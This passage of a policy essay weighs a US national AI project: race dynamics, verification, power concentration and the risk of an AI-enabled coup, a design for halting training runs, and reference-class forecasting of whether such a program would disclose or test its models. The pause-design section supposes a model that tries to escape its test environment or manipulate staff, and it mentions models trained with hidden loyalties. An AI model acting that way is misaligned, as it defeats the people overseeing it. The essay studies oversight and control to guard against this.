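In this game, the United States does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would do better by racing whatever China did. The threshold is sensitive to the scores used, and rises to about 72 percent if being left behind scores −20 instead of 0. The lower score seems closer to the assumption that states fear being at an enemy's mercy above all else.

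The model also assumes that winning alone is worse than joint restraint. Leaders who trusted their engineers and their own intentions might disagree, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma after all. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. Those views reflect opinion in Washington in early 2025, but they don't show whether an agreement could work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

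Any such agreement would need a way to catch cheating. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Hastings-Woodhouse is less optimistic, and argues persuasively that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden training run leaves no physical trace like that in a data center. She proposes that an Energy Department laboratory develop ways to verify an agreement, including chips that won't run without a license. Estimates of how long this would take range from about 18 months for a prototype to several years for a system in use.

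### Who controls the project

Nearly everyone in this debate, including supporters of a national project, worries about the power it would give to a few people. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up more powerful than any leader in history. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system giving the United States a decisive advantage over other countries would also give its operators a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country.

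Forethought argues that centralizing AI development in one project would weaken outside checks on it. With no competing developers, few outsiders would have the technical skill to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so other people and companies would have weaker AI. It would work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could, leaving fewer independent centers of power.

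The most extreme danger is a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace many of them. A head of state might openly commission AI systems that obey only him, or an insider might secretly train a model to be loyal to one person. Competing developers could check one another's models for hidden loyalties, but a single project would have to find any such loyalties in its own models.

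Private ownership would not necessarily prevent this concentration of power. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects a handful of giant companies to absorb much of the economy, after which governments might take them over or be taken over by them. A national project could also spread its power more widely, for example by doing only the basic training and safety testing and letting private companies adapt and sell the models. But Forethought notes that a government can cancel such a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

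Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing AI development is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it concentrates power. It acknowledges that this could be wrong, for example if strong security is possible for one project but not for several, or if regulation fails to restrain companies. Forethought also puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and someone who thought it much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for a better chance to pause development.

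Its more useful conclusion is that good and bad versions of a national project differ more than one project differs from several. A version run jointly by several governments would at least give foreign partners a chance to object. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores that idea, though the group doesn't currently plan to continue the work.

### Designing a project that can stop

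Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AI development. She proposes seven safety features to make a centralized project less dangerous, based partly on interviews with experts. Two are the intelligence office and the verification work. A third is a plan for using AI to do AI research, with a hard limit on how much it may speed up the work. She reasons that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. The other four features cover reporting, pauses, a board, and auditing.

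Technical teams would report to project leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, rose by a set amount. The compute trigger comes from company safety frameworks. By her account, OpenAI repeated its evaluations at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Teams would report at a level well below the one that triggers a pause, so leaders would have some warning.

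For emergencies, she borrows from CRITIC, a government system set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The National Security Agency could run a similar channel to send warnings about a model to the president and the project's overseers at the same time.

Suppose a junior engineer notices at night that a model in training has tried to break out of its test environment. The engineer would call a designated senior colleague, who would have to pause the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have an hour to send a justification to the audit and risk teams. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the board. The president could also order a pause,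 but the order would go through the same senior colleague because the data center would have no outside connection.

This feature resembles factory practice more than anything in AI. Toyota production workers can pull a cord to stop the line when they see a problem. A spy or a disgruntled employee could misuse the same power in an AI project, but the need for senior approval would limit the damage to about an hour of training. That loss seems small compared with missing warnings, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

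The project would also have scheduled pauses before and after the main training run, before staff began using the model, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. At each pause, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board accepted it. Nuclear regulators already make developers prove safety this way. They expect reactor designers to show that a severe core meltdown would occur less than once in 10,000 years on average.

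Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model far more capable than today's. If the project followed its own rules, it would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for years. She accepts this, but a president who started the project to beat China might not.

A board of civilian technical experts would decide whether the project could train a larger model or use a finished one for particular kinds of research. Its members would have the same access to data centers, staff and information as on-site contractors. They would judge only technical safety and leave diplomacy and military strategy to others, though she admits that technical safety is hard to separate from these.

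Members of the proposed body would be chosen like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. But that board can only advise, so the proposal would also give the new body the power to refuse, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has. In effect, Congress would write into law the authority that Admiral Rickover held over the Navy's reactors.

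Board members' independence would be hard to protect. In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said he was given no cause. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had let Trump keep two members of other independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals. Congress can give a board a veto, but may not be able to stop a president from replacing the board's members.

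An audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. It would be modeled on the government's inspectors general and an Anthropic team that tries to show how the company's own safety methods could fail. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stopping point but have no say over whether to continue, so it would have less reason to produce a convenient number. A 1983 National Research Council report on hazards such as chemicals recommended keeping risk estimates distinct from decisions about what to do, but did not recommend separate staff for each. Hastings-Woodhouse does, because the pressure to underestimate risk would be so strong. Experts disagree so widely about AI risk, though, that even an honest estimate could be far off.

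Her reporting system also includes a dissent channel, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A researcher who thought an experiment was unsafe could take the objection to three people, ideally experts from outside the researcher's chain of command. The researcher could stay anonymous by having someone else argue the case, and could appeal the decision. Unlike a complaints hotline, this channel would require the project to answer the objection.

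### Putting security first

After a year of research and more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, concluded that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They argue that until the labs are secure, faster American progress helps China at least as much as it helps the United States. Readers can't check much of the evidence, because most of the sources are anonymous and Harris and Harris redacted parts of their report.

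The Harrises would protect the work before speeding it up. The government would support a new, highly secure data center far from any city, staffed by vetted contractors, and would try to replace Chinese-made components that could contain hidden weaknesses. Intelligence officers would hunt for spies and sabotage rival projects in China, since the Harrises don't think defense alone can work. They recognize that the sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict. It would also make oversight harder, because details of the AI work would be mixed up with those of secret operations abroad.

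The proposal models control of the finished system on the nuclear chain of command. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, and the project would check whether any of them was under foreign influence or duress. Nobody could use a highly persuasive model alone. Overseers would talk directly to researchers instead of relying on managers, and staff would have a duty to report problems. Leaders would need to be able to halt development after a serious security breach, or if the evidence suggested they could not control the AI.

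This is less complete than Hastings-Woodhouse's design, which gives a board outside the chain of command the right to say no. The Harrises mostly add safeguards within that chain, and they leave open how many people must approve a decision, which decisions count as major, and who would check the people in charge. They also admit that checks take time and that security will keep important information within a small group.

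Their plan would also bring back some of the commercial pressure that a government project is supposed to remove. The Energy Department would supervise, but companies would do most of the work, because most of the specialists interviewed doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Investors would fund much of it and receive profits from models that the project could safely sell. They would lose money during a pause, so they would have a strong reason to lobby against one.

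### What the law allows

An agency could already adopt much of Hastings-Woodhouse's design through internal orders and contract terms, but those would last only as long as the agency's leaders wanted them to. The table shows where each main feature comes from and what Congress would have to add.

| Feature | Borrowed from | Possible under existing law | Needs a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports triggered by time, compute or capability | Company frameworks; CRITIC for emergencies | Yes | Only to make the duty permanent |
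| Staff power to stop training | Factories and other workplaces | Yes | Only to make the power permanent |
| Safety cases | Nuclear licensing; company pledges | Yes, if project leaders judge them | To give an independent board the decision |
| Board with a veto | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Only a board the president could overrule | Yes |
| Internal audit | Inspectors general; Anthropic | Yes, with an in-house team | To create a special inspector general |
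| Separate risk monitoring | Advice on chemicals and other hazards | Yes | No |
| Dissent channel | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes | To strengthen protection from retaliation |

The law on retaliation needs work. It protects employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but a researcher might honestly fear a model without being able to prove that much. Hastings-Woodhouse supports a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The main statutes also exclude intelligence agencies, whose staff have weaker protections, so employees would be less protected if the NSA ran the project than if the Energy Department did.

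The Gladstone plan needs less new law but more money. The Energy Department can already sign contracts with AI companies and build secure sites, and a president can approve secret operations abroad if he notifies Congress. Harris and Harris think a national project would cost significantly more each year than the roughly $300 billion technology companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, a sum equal to nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. They want Congress to provide funds that do not expire at the end of the year, and they suggest tax breaks for investors.

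No government appears to have adopted either design, although a secret program could have copied parts of one. Under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department works with AI companies, as the Harrises recommend, but not on superintelligence. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which waives requirements, is nearly the opposite of what Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

If the United States started a centralized project by the end of 2030, there is perhaps a 40 percent chance that its written rules would let technical staff halt a training run. Energy Department safety rules already let contractors' workers stop a task that puts them in imminent danger, so the idea would be familiar. There is only about a 5 percent chance that Congress would create a board with veto power, since even after Chernobyl it gave the nuclear weapons sites a board that could only advise.

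## Is commercial practice the wrong reference class?

Commercial practice is a good guide to whether a government program would test its model, but a poor guide to whether anyone outside would see the results. A forecaster who wants one answer for "oversight" has to pick one set of past cases, and that choice can determine the forecast before the forecaster considers any evidence about the program. The inventors of the standard method for forecasting from past cases, which dates from the 1970s, knew about this weakness.

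### The outside view

*Intuitive Prediction*, a report by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) for the Pentagon's research agency, distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels of that type usually sell. People rely mostly on singular information, even when they have little of it. A builder who plans a project step by step sees that a strike, a late delivery and a bad winter are each unlikely, but overlooks how likely it is that at least one will happen.

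Kahneman and Tversky called this the internal approach. They proposed an external approach instead, in which the forecaster first asks how long such projects usually take. Forecasters now call the two approaches the inside view and the outside view.

Kahneman's best-known example came from his own work. His team was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. He asked his colleague Seymour, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. According to Kahneman's account in McKinsey Quarterly, Seymour estimated that 40 percent had failed and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Seymour had already known this when he made his own optimistic guess, but he had not used it.

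The 1977 procedure has five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates its average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes before, and then corrects the estimate:

corrected estimate = class average + predictability × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Predictability runs from 0 to 1. Suppose novels of a certain type sell 10,000 copies on average, an editor expects a new one to sell 50,000, and the predictability of the editor's guesses is 0.4. The corrected estimate is 26,000. If predictability were 0, the editor should estimate 10,000 for every novel of that type.

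Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. They also said that for some nearly unique questions, such as when doctors will find a cure for leukemia, experts have information only about the case itself. A government program to train a leading AI model is close to being such a case, because no state laboratory has yet matched the best commercial systems.

As a partial remedy, they suggested changing the quantity being forecast. Development costs are hard to compare across unrelated technologies, but percentage budget overruns are not. Similarly, no past case shows whether a state laboratory would publish a system card for a frontier model, but many show whether a state program told the public about dangers in its own technology before a court or a journalist forced it to.

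### One case, many classes

Every case belongs to many classes, and the classes can have very different averages. If a contractor secretly trained a large model for the Energy Department, the project would be an AI developer's training run, an Energy Department program, a secret weapons project and a big federal computing contract.

Kahneman and Tversky described the choice of reference class as a trade-off. For predicting a new novel's sales, the class of all hardcover novels gives the most data but mixes very different books. The author's earlier novels are more similar, but there may be only three, and the new one could sell better or worse than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

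Philosophers have not found a rule for choosing a reference class. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that part of the puzzle disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. The probability that a program publishes its results given that it is secret can differ from the probability given that former OpenAI staff run it, and both can be correct. But he concedes that this doesn't settle which probability to act on.

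Kahneman later advised using several reference classes. In remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting: an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), he says that if the classes agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they disagree, the forecaster needs to think more. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, thinks people now use "outside view" for so many kinds of reasoning that they should drop the term and name the method they mean. Otherwise a forecaster can choose the class that gives the answer they already wanted and present it as the neutral starting point.

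As a rough test, a new case fits a reference class poorly if it differs from the members more than they differ from one another. By that test, a classified state laboratory fits poorly with AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ in many ways, but they all sell to the public, and the laboratory does not. It resembles nuclear weapons programs more closely than AI companies in secrecy and control, but less closely in almost everything to do with the technology.

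### Five candidate classes

Five classes have a reasonable claim. The table compares them on the features that seem to matter most for oversight.

| Class | Who builds | Who may know | Who can refuse | What law applies | How fast rivals move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Private staff | The public, selectively; outside testers see more | The company, staff who quit, customers who leave | State laws, the EU AI Act, ordinary liability | New models every few months |
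| Defense contractors | Private staff, to military requirements | The military, Congress and auditors; the public gets summaries | A company can decline to bid; the military can reject the product | Procurement law and military standards | Years |
| Nuclear weapons programs | Mostly contractors at government sites | People with a clearance and a need to know | The president and senior officials; safety staff in a few programs | Atomic-energy law and internal orders | Years; the first Soviet test came four years after the first American one |
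| Intelligence agencies | Agency staff and cleared contractors | People with a clearance and a few committees | Agency heads, the White House, and courts for some surveillance | Intelligence statutes and executive orders | Days to months in cyber operations |
| Public bodies that regulate themselves | The agency or its contractors | Often the public | The agency's own leaders | General statutes and the agency's own rules | Often no rival |

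Defense contracting is less secretive than outsiders might expect. The Pentagon's test office and the Government Accountability Office have published years of criticism of the F-35 fighter, including counts of its unresolved defects, while keeping many details of its performance secret. They could do the same for a government AI program. But the F-35's faults became public partly because Congress was paying for thousands of aircraft over decades. Auditors would have less time and less reason to examine a model that one agency trains once.

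*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the strongest claim for using defense practice as the reference class. It argues that military systems must already meet assurance standards tied to established risk thresholds, and that current methods of evaluating foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT) are leading to a race to the bottom. If so, adopting commercial practice would weaken military oversight. The argument seems right for questions such as how often a targeting system may fail, where the military has decades of experience and AI companies have little. It is less convincing for dangers outside a system's mission, which military testers have had less reason to look for.

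Intelligence agencies resemble a state AI laboratory in a way that nuclear programs don't, because their hacking tools are software that a thief can copy in seconds. The tools also lose value as soon as the other side fixes the flaws they exploit. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. The White House published the rules in 2017, and the NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own earlier review. Outsiders can't check that figure, and it doesn't show how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it. Still, the process suggests that a secret program might privately warn the people who need to fix something while telling the public nothing.

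A government agency can regulate itself without secrecy. The Federal Aviation Administration runs American air traffic control and also regulates its safety, but a separate agency investigates accidents and publishes its findings. A civilian government AI laboratory might work like this, but a military one probably would not.

No reference class matches government or military AI on every feature. Only AI companies and intelligence agencies face rivals who move within months, and only AI companies routinely publish their findings. A state-directed consortium would have the developers and pace of a company and the secrecy of a weapons program, and there are few precedents for that combination.

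### The case for extending commercial practice

Commercial practice has one big advantage over the other four classes, because the people and tools would be the same as those in companies. The Pentagon gets its frontier models from companies, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to use commercial or open-source AI where they can. A consortium would draw on the companies' own researchers. Even a state laboratory would have to recruit from the companies, since few people elsewhere have trained a frontier model.

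Much of the companies' testing also consists of software, question sets and written procedures that a new laboratory could copy or license. Engineers use evaluations during training to check whether a change helped, so a laboratory that dropped them would build worse models. A commander also wants to know whether a model will ignore its instructions. A laboratory would have these reasons to test its models even if no outsider asked for the results.

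Expert staff will bring their methods to a new employer, but whether they keep publishing depends much more on the employer and on how dangerous they think publication is. In the 1930s, physicists worked at universities where scientists published almost everything. They took their instruments, methods and habits of criticism into the American bomb project, but not their openness. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including one on Leo Szilard, who urged other physicists to keep fission research secret before there was a government project to join. His success was limited or ambiguous, but the campaign probably contributed to later censorship.

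### The case against

AI companies disclose information and show restraint partly because customers, reporters, courts and legislators can put pressure on them. All four have less power over a government program.

A business can switch AI vendors, but an analyst whose agency requires her to use its own model can complain and still can't switch. Publicity also fails, because reporters can't write about results they never see, and an employee who leaks them risks prison.

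Liability is a weaker check on government and military projects than on commercial ones. The Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that members of the armed forces can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. Civilians have more rights, but Congress kept the government's immunity for decisions that involve policy judgment, which could include deploying a risky model. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Court extended some of this protection to military contractors. It shielded them from lawsuits over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition at least gives contractors a reason to tell officials about bad test results.

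Most of the AI statutes, finally, apply to companies or exempt national security, so they would do little to open up a secret program.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about why a builder would keep practices that help it build, and the second is about why it would drop practices that mostly help other people. Claude Gov already fits both, since Anthropic says it tested the models but seems to have published no system card for them.

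Commercial developers also do not always publish system cards. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Only a few companies have trained frontier models, they have published system cards for only a few years, and they copy one another, so ten cards from three companies are much weaker evidence than ten independent decisions to publish.

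### What nuclear history can support

The most popular alternative to the commercial comparison appears to be nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that they stand out among at least fifty things writers have compared to AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, for instance, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons warns that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks writers have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

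Gibbons finds the analogy useful up to a point on command and control. An American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The comparison rightly draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But a missile kills people directly within about half an hour, while any harm from a released model comes later, through the many people who misuse it. She wants to create time for the US government to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

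Her comparison would change if the government owned the model. The president could then decide how to use it, as with nuclear launches, which would increase the danger of misuse by one official. A secret model would also be less open to misuse by strangers, because it would not reach the many outside users from whom she expects harm.

Several other critics base their objection on private ownership. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings polar opposites because the government started and oversaw the bomb project. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, gives the same reason and adds that inspectors can track nuclear material, whereas anyone who has a model can copy it, and that no event like Hiroshima has made AI's risks undeniable.

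The ownership objection is strong against using the Manhattan Project to predict what OpenAI will do, but weak when the prediction is about a state laboratory, because the government would start and oversee the work. A forecaster who rejects nuclear precedents because companies build AI should give them more weight if a government builds it instead. The objections about copying and public alarm still apply.

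The economic historian Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that greed, junk bonds and financial engineering drive today's AI race, and he repeats a colleague's point that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This difference would partly remain if the government took charge of several AI companies, because their debts and shareholders would not disappear. Officials who wanted to pause might therefore face financial pressure that General Leslie Groves never faced when he ran the Manhattan Project. Tooze also thinks people tend to take comfort in historical analogies and miss how new their situation is. That criticism applies at least as well to the assumption that commercial practice will continue.

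Hatz defends comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. She finds that they can supply concepts, warn of approaches that failed and make ambitious proposals thinkable. The two technologies don't have to be alike for any of these uses, but they do for forecasters to take a base rate from nuclear history. She also reports earlier researchers' warning that the history of nuclear weapons is a single case and that the record of it may be biased. One case can show that something is possible, such as scientists who stop publishing, but not how often it happens.

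The nuclear reference class includes power plants as well as weapons. Hatz found a newer group of studies that draw on the regulation of nuclear power and are fairly optimistic about domestic safety rules for AI. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), the speakers argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international agreements, as it was for nuclear weapons. "The nuclear precedent" can therefore mean either a licensed power plant or a secret weapons site, and the two lead to opposite forecasts.

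### Forecasting one practice at a time

A better method is to give up looking for one right class and to forecast each practice separately. The forecaster lists the forms a program could take, gives each a probability, and estimates how likely the practice is under each form. The overall chance is the sum of the products:

chance of the practice = sum over all forms of (chance of the form × chance of the practice under that form)

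The following example uses round numbers chosen to illustrate the method. It concerns the most capable model that American national-security agencies rely on in some future year. In the first scenario, a company probably supplies the model under contract. In the second, the state has taken much more control.

| Form | Chance, first scenario | Chance, second scenario | Chance of a public system card | Chance of internal testing before use |
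|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted commercial model | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Directed consortium | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| State laboratory | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

In the first scenario, the chance of a public system card is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.05, or about 0.61. In the second, it falls to 0.35, while the chance of internal testing falls only from 0.93 to 0.90.

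The two results differ because the chance of a card depends heavily on who controls the model, while the chance of testing does not. Forecasters who disagree about whether Washington will take over the labs should therefore disagree about disclosure, and that question is worth debating before they forecast it. They can still agree about testing, where the debate would add little.

Most of the fall in the chance of a card comes from moving probability away from the contracted model, in which the state is a customer. For government programs alone (the consortium and the state laboratory), the chance of a card is about 0.16 in both scenarios and the chance of testing is about 0.87. An answer of 0.61 to a question about government programs would therefore be mostly a forecast of what companies will do.

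The contrast between the two practices depends on the inputs, especially the 0.80 for contracted models. That figure fits a military that uses the same model as everyone else, which already has a card, but it is too high for a government-only variant, since neither Claude Gov nor ChatGPT Mil appears to have one. If most contracted models were such variants and the figure were 0.30, the chance of a card would be 0.26 in the first scenario and 0.20 in the second. The form of the program would then matter much less, because the public would rarely get a card under any form.

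By contrast, the figure for state laboratories hardly matters. Doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10 would add less than half a percentage point in the first scenario. Forecasters with only a day for research should study how companies document their military models.

The first scenario also gives the two state-controlled forms more weight than the evidence supports through 2030, since together they seem less than 20 percent likely by then.

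The chance of a practice under a given form depends on the circumstances that would produce that form. A consortium set up after a rival stole a leading model would be more secretive than one set up to save a bankrupt company, so a forecaster who expects theft to be the cause should use less than 0.20 for its card. Yes-or-no questions also don't measure how good a practice is. A laboratory that ran one weak test would count as having tested, so a forecaster can infer little from the 0.90 about whether the tests would find a dangerous ability. The table needs a separate row for whether testers without a stake in the result had enough time and access to challenge it.

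For each row, the forecaster can then choose the class that fits the practice. AI companies are the natural guide to whether a program would test for dangerous abilities, because its staff would come from them. Secret weapons and intelligence programs are a better guide to what it would publish. Defense contracting suits questions about reliability, and self-regulating agencies suit the question of who could stop the work. Where two classes seem to fit but give different answers, the forecaster should follow Kahneman's advice and find out why the answers differ before averaging them.

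### Observations that should change the forecast

An observation helps us choose between reference classes if it is much more likely under one than under another. Security clearances for AI researchers are weak evidence, because companies that merely sell to the Pentagon need them too. The observations below would distinguish the classes better.

| Observation | Class it favors | Practice it affects most |
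|---|---|---|
| A company publishes a system card for a government-only model | AI companies | Disclosure |
| The government's new test methods for national-security AI include deception and bioweapons | AI companies | Testing |
| CAISI starts publishing evaluations again | AI companies | Disclosure |
| The full D.C. Circuit rules for Anthropic over the Pentagon's blacklisting | AI companies | Deployment, because vendors could refuse some uses |
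| The Pentagon agrees to cover an AI company's losses from accidents | Defense contractors or nuclear programs | Deployment, because the company would have less to lose |
| Congress makes some AI research secret by law | Nuclear weapons programs | Disclosure |
| The president orders companies to hand over computing power for one project | Nuclear weapons programs | Deployment and disclosure |
| The NSA trains large models of its own instead of adapting purchased ones | Intelligence agencies | Disclosure and outside testing |
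| A civilian agency builds a model and lets an outside body investigate accidents | Open self-regulating bodies | Incident reporting |

A secrecy law for AI research would be an especially clear sign that Congress had begun to think of AI as a weapon, because Congress would be unlikely to pass one otherwise. Under atomic-energy law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. AI research has no such rule.

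To illustrate how far one observation might move a forecast, suppose a government is ten times as likely to issue a compulsory order for computing power if it is forming a consortium as it is under either other form. In the first scenario, seeing such an order would raise the chance of a consortium from 0.22 to about 0.74. The chance of a public system card would fall from 0.61 to 0.34, while the chance of internal testing would fall only from 0.93 to 0.91.

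Such changes could come suddenly. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that while the main scientific problems in AI remain unsolved, extra funding does little to speed progress, and governments gain little by breaking off cooperation. Once researchers have reduced the work to engineering problems that large teams can work on in parallel, a state might believe that a huge, urgent project could reach AGI within a few years. Its reasons for openness could then disappear almost at once, and a decade of published system cards would be poor evidence of practice in the following year.

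Part of Levin and Maas's argument is now out of date. They expected that private companies could not afford such a sprint, and put the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak spending at about $80 billion a year. Technology companies were expected to spend more than three times as much on infrastructure in 2025. Because companies began the sprint, a government that wanted to join it could redirect them instead of starting its own. Levin and Maas did foresee that a state might secretly support private firms and spread the work over many places, which would make the change harder for outsiders to see.

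They thought that persistent rumors would probably give away a secret national project. A halt in publication can also reveal one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. AI companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons, so missing papers are weaker evidence today. The evidence would be stronger if several competing companies stopped publishing safety results in the same few months, because they have usually wanted people to see those results.
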